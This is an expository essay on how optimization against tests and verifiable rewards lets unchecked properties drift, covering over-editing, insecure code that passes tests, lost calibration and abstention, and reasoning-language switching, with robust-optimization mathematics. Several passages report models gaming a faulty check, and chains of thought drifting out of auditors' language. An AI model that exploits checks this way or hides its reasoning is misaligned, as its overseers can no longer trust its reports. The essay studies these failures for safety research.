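# Robust optimization, safety margins and staying close to a base model as protection for properties that checks do not measure

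## Valid outputs, unchecked properties and the choice between them

Engineers and computer scientists often let a machine propose many candidates and then keep one. For example, a program tries thousands of shapes for a beam, or a language model writes twenty versions of the same function. A *check* accepts or rejects each candidate. The check might be a strength calculation for the beam, or a suite of unit tests for the function, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. An output that passes is a *valid output*. Usually a great many outputs are valid, and the common rule is to take the one with the highest *score*, the number that the optimizer maximizes. The score may be a separate quantity, such as weight or cost, or the check's own pass or fail result.

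People nearly always care about more than this. An *unchecked property* is something they care about that neither the check nor the score measures. It can get worse without anyone intending it, while every check still passes. Several fields choose among valid outputs in ways that stop short of the extreme. Structural engineers apply safety factors, and operations researchers use robust optimization and chance constraints. People who train language models penalize distance from an earlier version of the model, pick at random from a pool of good candidates, or train the model to match what humans typically write.

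### One bug and its many patches

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error. Changing one line fixes it, and the fixed function passes all five of the task's tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, handling of missing values and the resampling of a curve. Its patch passes the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues then gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

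The five tests do not distinguish between these patches. Researchers in automated program repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given test suite, which is a weaker claim than "correct". Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that, in one study they audited, 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developer's own fix. A patch can therefore look different from the developer's and still be correct, so variety among valid outputs is not a fault in itself.

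Edit size is the most visible unchecked property in the example, but it is easy to misread. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, removed each block of changed lines in turn and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python coding tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may well want. About 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. When Goel and colleagues probed such blocks with fresh inputs, 89% changed what the program does, for instance by raising an error on a nearby input, even though the task tests passed with or without them. Judged by those tests alone, human developers' patches contained slightly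 more unneeded code than the models' patches did, though a stricter standard of need reversed the order.

Readability is harder to measure, so the best evidence comes from asking reviewers. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged. They rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for bugs that the tests had missed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems.

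Code can pass its tests and still be insecure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program built a shell command from an outside user's text, which let an attacker insert commands. The model added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. Every test passed because they all used harmless input. The study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, but stronger models have had the same trouble. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on adding features to real projects. With the best combination, Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework, 57% of the solutions worked, but 11.8% both worked and were secure. Human programmers had once committed vulnerable code for these same tasks, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary work.

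Speed can go unchecked even when improving it is the whole point of a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes that coding agents made to fix performance problems, and only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. It also reran 30 of the merged changes and found that nine gave no significant gain or made the code slower.

### Drift, and what it costs to prevent it

An unchecked property can change, but it doesn't have to. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared older and newer models on bugs that both had fixed and found processor time almost unchanged. On the same 71 bugs, patches from Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 0.048 seconds more than those from Claude Sonnet 4, a ratio of 1.007. Here, *drift* means an unintended change in an unchecked property that comes from optimizing something else.

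In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), the model MiniMax-2.5 wrote a program to handle web traffic. When the model had no tests to work from, 25% of attacks on the program succeeded. When it used test feedback to repair its code until the code passed all the functional tests, 42% succeeded, apparently because the repairs opened new weaknesses in the code paths that the tests exercised. The rate was 25% again in the study's third condition, so the result is evidence that drift can happen in a test loop, but not much evidence of how often it does.

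Where a property can be measured, adding it to the score often works. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to repair bugs, once with a reward for correctness alone and once with an added penalty for editing more than the known minimal fix. The penalty reduced excess editing from 0.189 to 0.050 (roughly, the share of the function's tokens changed beyond what the minimal fix required), and the share of bugs fixed rose slightly. They could apply this penalty only because they had planted the bugs themselves and so knew the smallest fix. When they also added a measure of how tangled the code was to the reward, both excess editing and tangledness got worse. Protective methods are useful for the properties that cannot be scored this way, including those nobody has thought of.

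These methods may lower the score or task performance compared with unrestricted optimization. When Zhao and colleagues warned their agents about the likely type of vulnerability, the code became more secure, but the share of working solutions fell by 7 points. A method can also leave performance unchanged or improve it. When Zhu and colleagues merely asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, edits shrank and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. The right answer on that benchmark is always a small edit, so it would be rash to expect the method to avoid a loss elsewhere.

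### Two ways of applying pressure

The *base model* is the model before any optimization against the score. It assigns a probability to every possible patch. Two common methods push its output toward higher scores.

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs from the base model, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. With n = 1 this is ordinary use of the model, and as n grows the procedure selects more strongly for high scores.

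*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, changes the model itself. The model writes several answers to a task and an automatic check runs on each. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers which passed become more likely and answers which failed become less so. The cycle repeats over many tasks. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define the method by its use of automatically checkable signals in place of a model of human preferences, and note that typical versions also penalize distance from the base model. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ the base model, such a version maximizes

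$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi}[\,y \text{ passes the check}\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the distance counts.

The first term gives every valid output the same credit, so the one-line patch and the 60-line patch each earn 1. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes RLVR for this, because the objective specifies what counts as success but not how the model should achieve it. In the paper's bug-fixing experiment, the RLVR model began rewriting programs from scratch.

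### Density ratio and KL divergence

Describing how far optimization has moved a model requires a measure of distance between probability distributions. Suppose the base model fixes our bug with a short patch 80% of the time and a long patch 20% of the time, and both always pass. Suppose also that the score comes from another program, which happens to rate the long patches, with their extra safeguards, higher, although nobody asked for longer patches.

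Under best-of-n with n = 3, a short patch is selected only if all three draws are short, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Long patches therefore make up 48.8% of the results, up from 20%.

The *density ratio* of an output is how many times more likely it is under the optimized distribution than under the base model:

| | Base model | Best-of-3 | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short patch | 0.80 | 0.512 | 0.64 |
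| Long patch | 0.20 | 0.488 | 2.44 |

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected logarithm of that ratio, with the expectation over the optimized distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=0.512\,\ln 0.64+0.488\,\ln 2.44\approx 0.21 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit for a divergence computed with the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number (here about 0.18), so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

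KL divergence is an average over everything the model might write, while a density ratio belongs to a single output, so a rare output can have a very high ratio even when the KL divergence is low. Best-of-n limits both. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the density ratio of an output as $n\,u^{\,n-1}$, where $u$ is the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher. (The formula assumes that ties in the score are negligible. The two-patch example has many ties, so it needs the longer calculation above.) Since $u$ is at most 1, best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. If one in a hundred of the base model's patches has an injection hole, best-of-16 returns such a patch at most 16 times in a hundred, whatever the score rewards.

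The KL divergence of best-of-n grows more slowly still. When each output is rare, as any exact 60-line patch is, it is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) identifies the $(n-1)/n$ as the amount by which a simpler estimate is too high. RLVR has no built-in limit on this divergence, so with enough training, a kind of patch that the base model almost never wrote can become the usual one.

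Best-of-n shifts an unchecked property only if the score is related to that property. If the score in the example had been only pass or fail, all the candidates would have tied. A random pick among them would have kept the 80/20 split, and the KL divergence would have been zero.

### Accident and exploitation

The generator in these cases isn't trying to evade the check. Long patches became common through selection alone, because they happened to be rated higher; in RLVR, training pressure would have caused the change. A deliberately hostile generator, by contrast, looks for the accepted output that does the most harm, even if that output is rare in ordinary use. Evidence about typical outputs is then of little use, and the defence has to rely on a stronger check or on worst-case guarantees.

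A faulty check is an awkward case in between. Damani and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic puzzles with a deliberately faulty check, and RLVR ended in a degenerate solution that satisfied the check without solving the puzzles. No one intended harm there either, but wrong answers earned the reward, so training pushed the model directly toward exploiting the fault. With a property like edit size, the check can work correctly, accepting the patches it should regardless of their length.

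### Away from the limit, or close to a reference

A protective method follows one of two strategies, and this choice strongly affects what the method gives up and which unchecked properties it protects.

One strategy is to choose outputs that are well within the limits of the check. The *margin* of an output is its distance from the point at which the check would fail. Suppose the test suite also rejected any patch that took longer than two seconds to run. A patch that takes 1.9 seconds has a margin of 0.1 seconds and could fail on a slightly slower server, while one that takes 0.8 seconds would pass even on a server twice as slow. Robust optimization, chance constraints and safety factors all work by keeping a margin. They need a check that measures a quantity, and most unit tests return only pass or fail. They also protect only the property being measured, so a wide margin on running time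 does nothing about the 60 unnecessary lines.

The other strategy is to stay close to a reference distribution, which may be the base model or a collection of what human developers typically write. KL penalties, random choice among good candidates and training on human examples are all ways to do this. If short patches are common in the reference, they stay fairly common in an optimized distribution near it, even if no one has defined "short" or noticed that it mattered. The strategy is attractive because it can protect many properties at once, but it depends on the reference having them. If a base model habitually writes sprawling or insecure patches, the optimized model inherits the habit, and staying closer to the base model preserves more of it.

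## Why optimizing one thing changes others

Any one of four mechanisms can cause drift: competition for shared resources, optima that lie on a constraint, correlation with the score, and selection on error. They need different remedies, though real cases often involve more than one mechanism.

### Competition for shared resources

A recommender system has a limited number of places on a screen. If it gives one more of them to a video that earns advertising money, it has one fewer for everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of this kind of competition. The model describes the state of the world, $s$, by $L$ numbers called attributes, each of which measures something people care about. It makes these assumptions:

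- People's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- A state is feasible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and also rises with every attribute. Every attribute therefore uses up part of a common budget.
- Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$, below which it cannot fall.
- The optimizer maximizes a proxy, which rises with each of $J$ attributes and ignores the rest, with $J<L$. It moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

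Theorem 1 then states that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, every omitted attribute $k$ ends at its floor: $s^*_k=b_k$.

To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor at $s^*$. Lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which the optimizer could use to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the process could not have settled at $s^*$. This holds however much people value the omitted attribute, because the proxy doesn't include that value.

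Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender that has four attributes. Utility is their sum, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. With floors of zero and starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, one possible path looks like this:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Utility |
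|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the two attributes in the proxy started out neglected. After the midpoint it does harm, which the proxy doesn't show because it keeps rising. In the paper's calculation, utility eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes form the proxy.

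Theorem 1 doesn't establish harm by itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a state with the omitted attributes at their minimum values may still be optimal, and that the process may never converge. A second theorem gives the conditions for harm. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. For any chosen level of utility, a low enough minimum then guarantees that optimization ends below that level.

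How far this carries over to code or language models depends mostly on whether the properties share a budget. The theorem doesn't apply where they don't. A patch's length and its correctness, for example, need not compete, and the penalty that Zhu and colleagues put on excess editing reduced it without reducing the number of bugs fixed. The theorem also describes the result of complete optimization, while real training stops earlier. In the same model, small gains in the proxy near the starting point are gains in utility if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the margin and the optimizer wastes nothing. The same holds if the optimizer keeps every omitted attribute constant, although according to the paper this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes.

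Many scores include every attribute people care about but weigh the attributes badly, and Neth (2026) objected that the model does not cover them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every attribute and differ from people's values only in how they trade one attribute against another. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper shows that if the feasible set is bounded, fully optimizing some proxy of this kind leaves people with utility $\eta$ or less if and only if some state on the frontier gives them utility $\eta$ or less.

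The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and whose learned goal depends on both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both is still highest when the restaurant serves the most meals and satisfaction is lowest. The theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, and Cross and colleagues say they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one. Optimizing a proxy that rises with every attribute does at least lead to the frontier, so it never sacrifices one attribute without gaining in another.

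### Optima on the boundary

Optimization also uses up slack, and it does this even when the score includes everything people want on an ordinary day. Suppose a server has 4 gigabytes of memory to divide between a cache, $x$, and a buffer, $y$, and the cache can take at most 3. Each gigabyte of cache adds 3 units of throughput, and each gigabyte of buffer adds 2. The problem is a linear program:

$$\text{maximize } 3x+2y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 4,\;\; x\le 3,\;\; x,y\ge 0.$$

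No point inside the permitted region can be the best, because adding a little memory to either use would raise the score. Along an edge, the score either stays constant or rises toward one end, so at least one corner is optimal. The four corners score 0 at (0, 0), 9 at (3, 0), 11 at (3, 1) and 8 at (0, 4). The optimum is therefore 3 gigabytes of cache and 1 of buffer, which reaches both limits.

That solution leaves no free memory, because the optimization used all of it and no check measured how much was left. If a system update later uses another 0.1 gigabytes, the configuration will no longer fit. Reducing both amounts by 5% would have left 0.2 gigabytes free and lowered throughput by 5%.

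A small change in an estimate can also move the optimum from one corner to another. If the buffer were worth 2.9 units per gigabyte instead of 2, the optimum would stay at (3, 1), which yields 11.9 units compared with 11.6 at (0, 4). At 3.1 units per gigabyte, (0, 4) yields 12.4 compared with 12.1, so the optimal design has no cache. The 7% change in one estimated coefficient eliminates the cache for a throughput gain of about 2%.

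An optimum can lie inside the limits if the score peaks there, which a linear score never does. For example, if throughput peaked at 2 gigabytes of cache and 1 of buffer and fell off beyond that, the best configuration would leave a gigabyte free.

### Correlation with the score

Best-of-n involves no budget and need not reach any limit, but it can still move an unchecked property if the property happens to go together with the score. When score and property are jointly normal, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $Z$ be the score in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A property $Q$ with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the score then has the form

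$$Q=\mu+\rho\,\sigma Z+R,$$

where the remainder $R$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z$. Best-of-n selects on $Z$ alone, so the average of $R$ stays at zero. The average of $Z$ rises from zero to $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, and the property shifts on average by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,m_n.$$

For $n=100$, $m_n$ is about 2.5. Suppose the correlation between a patch's speed and its readability is −0.3. Picking the fastest of 100 patches then lowers readability by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations on average. A patch at that level is less readable than about 77% of the base model's patches.

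A correlation of −0.3 is weak enough that a programmer who compared a handful of patches would probably miss it, since speed accounts for only 9% of the variance in readability. Reading a single selected patch would not reveal the drop in average readability either, because roughly one selected patch in five would still be more readable than the base model's average. The drop grows slowly with $n$. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises $m_n$ to 3.2 and lowers average readability by only another 0.2 standard deviations.

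With zero correlation, the mean doesn't shift however large $n$ becomes, and with a positive correlation the property improves. This is a good reason not to assume that every unchecked property gets worse. But the formula depends on joint normality. If strange formatting is common among both the worst-scoring and the best-scoring outputs, its correlation with the score can be zero even though selecting the best outputs makes it more common.

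The reward in RLVR is usually just a pass or a fail, and the theory predicts less about unchecked properties in this case. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many distributions over valid outputs earn the maximum reward. The reward alone doesn't favour one over another, so the effect on an unchecked property depends on the path training takes. Variety, for example, often declines. Single answers become more accurate, but repeated attempts together solve fewer problems, sometimes fewer than the base model's attempts did.

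Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derive one route in a simplified model. If RLVR includes a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the new share of a style $s$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(s)\,\bigl[1+(e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\bigr],$$

where $\pi_0(s)$ is the style's share under the base model and $\mu(s)$ is how often the base model answers correctly in that style. With a light penalty, each style's share is simply multiplied by its success rate and rescaled. Imagine a model that reasons in Ukrainian 90% of the time and is right 40% of the time when it does, but is right 60% of the time in English. The share of English rises from 10% to only 14%.

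Training without the penalty has no such anchor. If each round brought fresh problems and the success rates stayed the same, the odds of English would grow by half every round, and after ten rounds English would make up 87% of the reasoning. This greatly simplifies training, but it explains how a modest advantage can grow until one language dominates.

### Selection on error

A score is often an estimate of something else, and estimates have errors. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one will usually be too high, because a candidate is more likely to rank first if its error raised its score. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

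Suppose each candidate's true quality and the error in its score are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates will score about 3.5 above the mean, but half of that is error, so its true quality is only about 1.8 above the mean.

Shrinking every score halfway toward the mean would remove the disappointment, but it would not change which candidate wins as long as all the scores are equally noisy. If some scores are noisier than others, the candidates with noisier scores win too often, and shrinking each score according to its reliability leads to better choices. Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian adjustment of this sort.

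The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest score tends to be overrated. It matters for unchecked properties because scoring errors usually have causes. If a scoring program overrates long patches, picking the patch with the highest score favors long patches, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If the errors in this example are normally distributed, the chosen patch is still better than average, but if they are heavy-tailed, a very high score may be almost all error.

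If an agent's values are wrong about even one state, optimizing them can lead to the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and therefore four possible settings. The agent and people give the same ratings to three settings, the highest of which is 0.9. The fourth makes two trains crash, and people rate it 0 while the agent rates it 1. An evaluation that sampled settings at random would find agreement three times out of four, but fully optimizing the agent's values always picks the crash. The paper proves a similar result for continuous worlds. However tightly the rate and size of disagreement are limited, some proxy meets the limits and still has its maximum at the worst possible state. The proof constructs this proxy by adding a thin spike to the score at that state. Cross and colleagues say this construction is not particularly natural, so the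 theorem gives more reason to doubt average agreement as a guarantee than to expect disaster.

### Calibration and abstention under RLVR

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward calibration. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 at any level of confidence, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining, so training should make guessing more common.

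In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it without a KL penalty, using questions from HotpotQA that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

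| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA itself, plain RLVR seems to have improved calibration. I would be wrong to read much into that, as simple addition shows.

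The model was overconfident throughout, so adding its calibration error to its accuracy gives its approximate average confidence. This was about 93% for the base model and 100% after RLVR, both on HotpotQA and on the other sets. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA because the model was right more often, but its confidence no longer gave any information about which answers were right.

The remedy adds a penalty for miscalibration, known as the Brier score. If the model reports confidence $q$, its reward is

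$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\bigl(q-\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\bigr)^2.$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q=p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the experiment, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and rose on the other datasets.

In a second experiment, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Average confidence on problems from a mathematics competition also rose, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but calibration got worse.

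Abstention can also fall sharply. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, wrote mathematics problems that have no answer because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement training could make models decline to answer over 80% less often. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, models largely resumed declining them, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

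Some of these changes appear before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Tu and colleagues compared models at successive stages of training on factual questions. Qwen2.5-14B left 1,136 questions unanswered before supervised fine-tuning, 102 after it, and 103 after reinforcement learning. Its calibration error rose from 0.60 to 0.69 with supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and its reinforcement-trained successor, R1, left 81, but calibration error on the questions both attempted fell from 0.50 to 0.32.

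### The language of reasoning

The language a model reasons in can drift, as edit size and story style can, but it is easier to measure. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people who want to follow or audit it must be able to read it. A check on the final answer doesn't measure the language of the reasoning.

The clearest experiment is in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), which trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics problems translated into Ukrainian. When the reward depended only on correct answers, Ukrainian fell from 82.9% to 0.3% of the words in the model's reasoning, and English replaced it. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. Both changes happened mainly between training steps 100 and 250.

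Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian prevented the switch, but accuracy rose noticeably less than it had without that reward. Two other remedies had a similar effect without changing the reward. One run with less random sampling during training ended with 81.9% of words in Ukrainian and 64.2% accuracy. Training on problems in four languages instead of one gave 79.6% and 63.5%. Both remedies lost roughly two fifths of the gain in accuracy. These results fit the paper's explanation that the model occasionally tries English, succeeds more often when it does, and so becomes more likely to try it again. They also suggest that most of the lost accuracy comes from the model's weaker reasoning in Ukrainian, since two different ways of keeping it in Ukrainian reduced the gain by about the same amount.

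Other combinations of model and language turned out very differently under the same accuracy-only training:

| Model and language | Words in that language, before | After | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 82.9% | 0.3% | 17.1 |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 98.8% | 99.3% | 4.9 |
| Llama, Thai | 94.2% | 84.1% | 16.3 |
| Qwen, Thai | 87.2% | 8.3% | 31.7 |
| Llama, Japanese | 97.0% | 96.4% | 6.6 |
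| Qwen, Chinese | 92.3% | 92.9% | 1.3 |

Llama gained almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian and kept most of its Thai, so a large gain doesn't always require a change of language. But a property that has held steady can still change later. Qwen kept 94% of its Korean after 2,000 steps on the school problems. When the training set also included harder problems, it kept 14.5%.

A larger study found a smaller loss of accuracy from reasoning in the user's language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models in 11 languages and rewarded either English reasoning or reasoning in the language of the question. On the languages used in training, English reasoning scored an average of only 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, and one small model showed gaps of more than ten points on easy mathematics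 in some languages. Both versions included a language reward, so the study doesn't show what accuracy-only training would have done. It did find another kind of drift, in which training in one language sometimes caused severe losses on other tasks in other languages, even while performance improved elsewhere.

Accuracy-only training can also leave a model's reasoning language unchanged. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) first used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to reason in Greek, which the base models had done in none of 1,000 traces. They then applied RLVR with no reward for language, and 98.2% of the reasoning stayed in Greek. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned model seldom reasoned in English on Greek questions, so training had little English to reinforce. The share of answers that ignored the requested format also fell from 24% to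 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards showed no such change.

One training run can improve one unchecked property and damage another. Oh and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with RLVR, then told it to play various characters, from a mathematician to a kindergartener. The training made its accuracy depend less on the character, raising the worst character's accuracy from 62% to 68% of the best one's. But its role-play consistency fell from 3.19 to 3.06 on a standard test. When they put varied characters into the training prompts and left the reward unchanged, consistency rose to 3.41 and the accuracy ratio to 82%, with no loss of average accuracy.

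## Robust optimization: staying valid under every error in a chosen set

Trimming both of the server's memory allocations by 5% would have left room for a later update, but the 5% was a guess. Robust optimization calculates the margin instead. The engineer first specifies a set of possible errors, called the *uncertainty set*. The optimizer then looks for the highest-scoring solution that stays valid under every error in the set.

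Allen Soyster studied an early version of robust optimization in 1973, and the method spread in the late 1990s. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, developed it for "hard" constraints, which a solution must satisfy whatever the data turn out to be. One of their examples is a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and then recombines them. The plant can't recombine more of a component than it has produced, and the yield from splitting is uncertain. A plan based on average yields may therefore require more of a component than the plant has.

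### The robust counterpart of one constraint

Consider a linear constraint with $n$ uncertain coefficients:

$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2+\dots+a_nx_n\le b.$$

The $x_j$ are the choices and the $a_j$ are data. Suppose each coefficient has an estimate $\bar a_j$ and can differ from it by at most $\hat a_j$, so that $a_j=\bar a_j+\eta_j\hat a_j$ with an error $\eta_j$ between −1 and 1. The constraint holds for every error vector in the uncertainty set $U$ exactly when it holds for the worst one:

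$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\max_{\eta\in U}\sum_j\eta_j\hat a_jx_j\;\le\; b.$$

This is the *robust counterpart* of the constraint. Its second term is the margin that the solution has to keep. If $w_j=\hat a_j|x_j|$ is the most that the error in coefficient $j$ can add, the margin depends on the shape of $U$ as follows:

- An *interval* set lets every error take any value from −1 to 1. In the worst case they all push the wrong way at full strength, so the margin is $\sum_j w_j$.
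- An *ellipsoidal* set requires $\sum_j\eta_j^2\le\Omega^2$, where $\Omega$ sets its size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin is $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$.
- A *budgeted* set lets at most $\Gamma$ coefficients deviate, each as far as its interval allows. The margin is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $w_j$. With $\Gamma=0$ there is no protection, and $\Gamma=n$ gives the interval set again.

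Suppose 100 programs share a server and each needs 1 gigabyte, give or take 0.1. With the interval set, the server must reserve 10 gigabytes beyond the expected 100. With an ellipsoid of $\Omega=3$ or a budget of $\Gamma=30$, it must reserve 3 extra gigabytes.

The budget comes from Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, who wanted a robust problem that ordinary linear programming software could solve. They use the fact that the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $w_j$ equals the smallest possible value of

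$$\Gamma z+\sum_j p_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad z+p_j\ge w_j,\;\; z,p_j\ge 0.$$

To see why, set $z$ to the $\Gamma$-th largest $w_j$ and let each $p_j$ be the amount by which $w_j$ exceeds $z$, or zero if it does not. Replacing the maximum with this expression keeps every constraint linear, and the method also works when the choices must be whole numbers. An ellipsoidal set leads to a convex but nonlinear problem, which solvers handle well unless some choices must be whole numbers. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) gives a more general rule. If the set contains all errors up to some size in a given norm, the margin is that size times the dual norm of $x$ (after any rescaling of the errors).

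A robust solution has to be fixed before anyone learns the data, and this can make the problem impossible even when every version of the data has a solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give a small example with two nonnegative choices that must sum to 1:

$$a\,x_1+x_2\ge 1,\qquad x_1+(2-a)\,x_2\ge 1,\qquad \tfrac12\le a\le\tfrac32.$$

The choice (1, 0) works when $a \ge 1$, and (0, 1) works when $a < 1$. But $x_1$ must be zero when $a=\tfrac12$, and $x_2$ must be zero when $a=\tfrac32$, so no single choice works for both values.

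### How likely a budgeted constraint is to fail

With $\Gamma$ below $n$, more coefficients can go wrong than the budget allows for. Bertsimas and Sim bound the probability that this breaks the constraint. They assume that the errors $\eta_j$ are independent, symmetric around zero and confined to the range from −1 to 1. They assume nothing else about the distribution. The bound is

$$\Pr[\text{violation}]\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

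The proof, for whole-number $\Gamma$, begins by removing the solution from the problem. Let $S$ contain the $\Gamma$ coefficients with the largest $w_j$, and let $w^*$ be the smallest of those. (If $w^*$ is zero, the margin already covers every error.) The solution keeps a margin of $\sum_{S}w_j$, so a violation requires $\sum_j\eta_jw_j>\sum_{S}w_j$ once each $\eta_j$ has absorbed the sign of $x_j$. Moving the terms in $S$ to the right gives

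$$\sum_{j\notin S}\eta_jw_j>\sum_{j\in S}w_j(1-\eta_j)\ge w^*\sum_{j\in S}(1-\eta_j).$$

Dividing by $w^*$ and rearranging turns this into $\sum_j\gamma_j\eta_j>\Gamma$, where $\gamma_j$ is 1 inside $S$ and at most 1 outside it.

The rest is a standard tail bound. For any $\theta>0$, Markov's inequality and independence give

$$\Pr\Bigl[\sum_j\gamma_j\eta_j\ge\Gamma\Bigr]\le e^{-\theta\Gamma}\prod_j \mathbb E\bigl[e^{\theta\gamma_j\eta_j}\bigr].$$

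Symmetry cancels the odd powers in each exponential series, and no error exceeds 1 in size, so each factor is at most $e^{\theta^2/2}$. The whole expression is therefore at most $\exp(n\theta^2/2-\theta\Gamma)$, and choosing $\theta=\Gamma/n$ gives the bound $\exp(-\Gamma^2/(2n))$.

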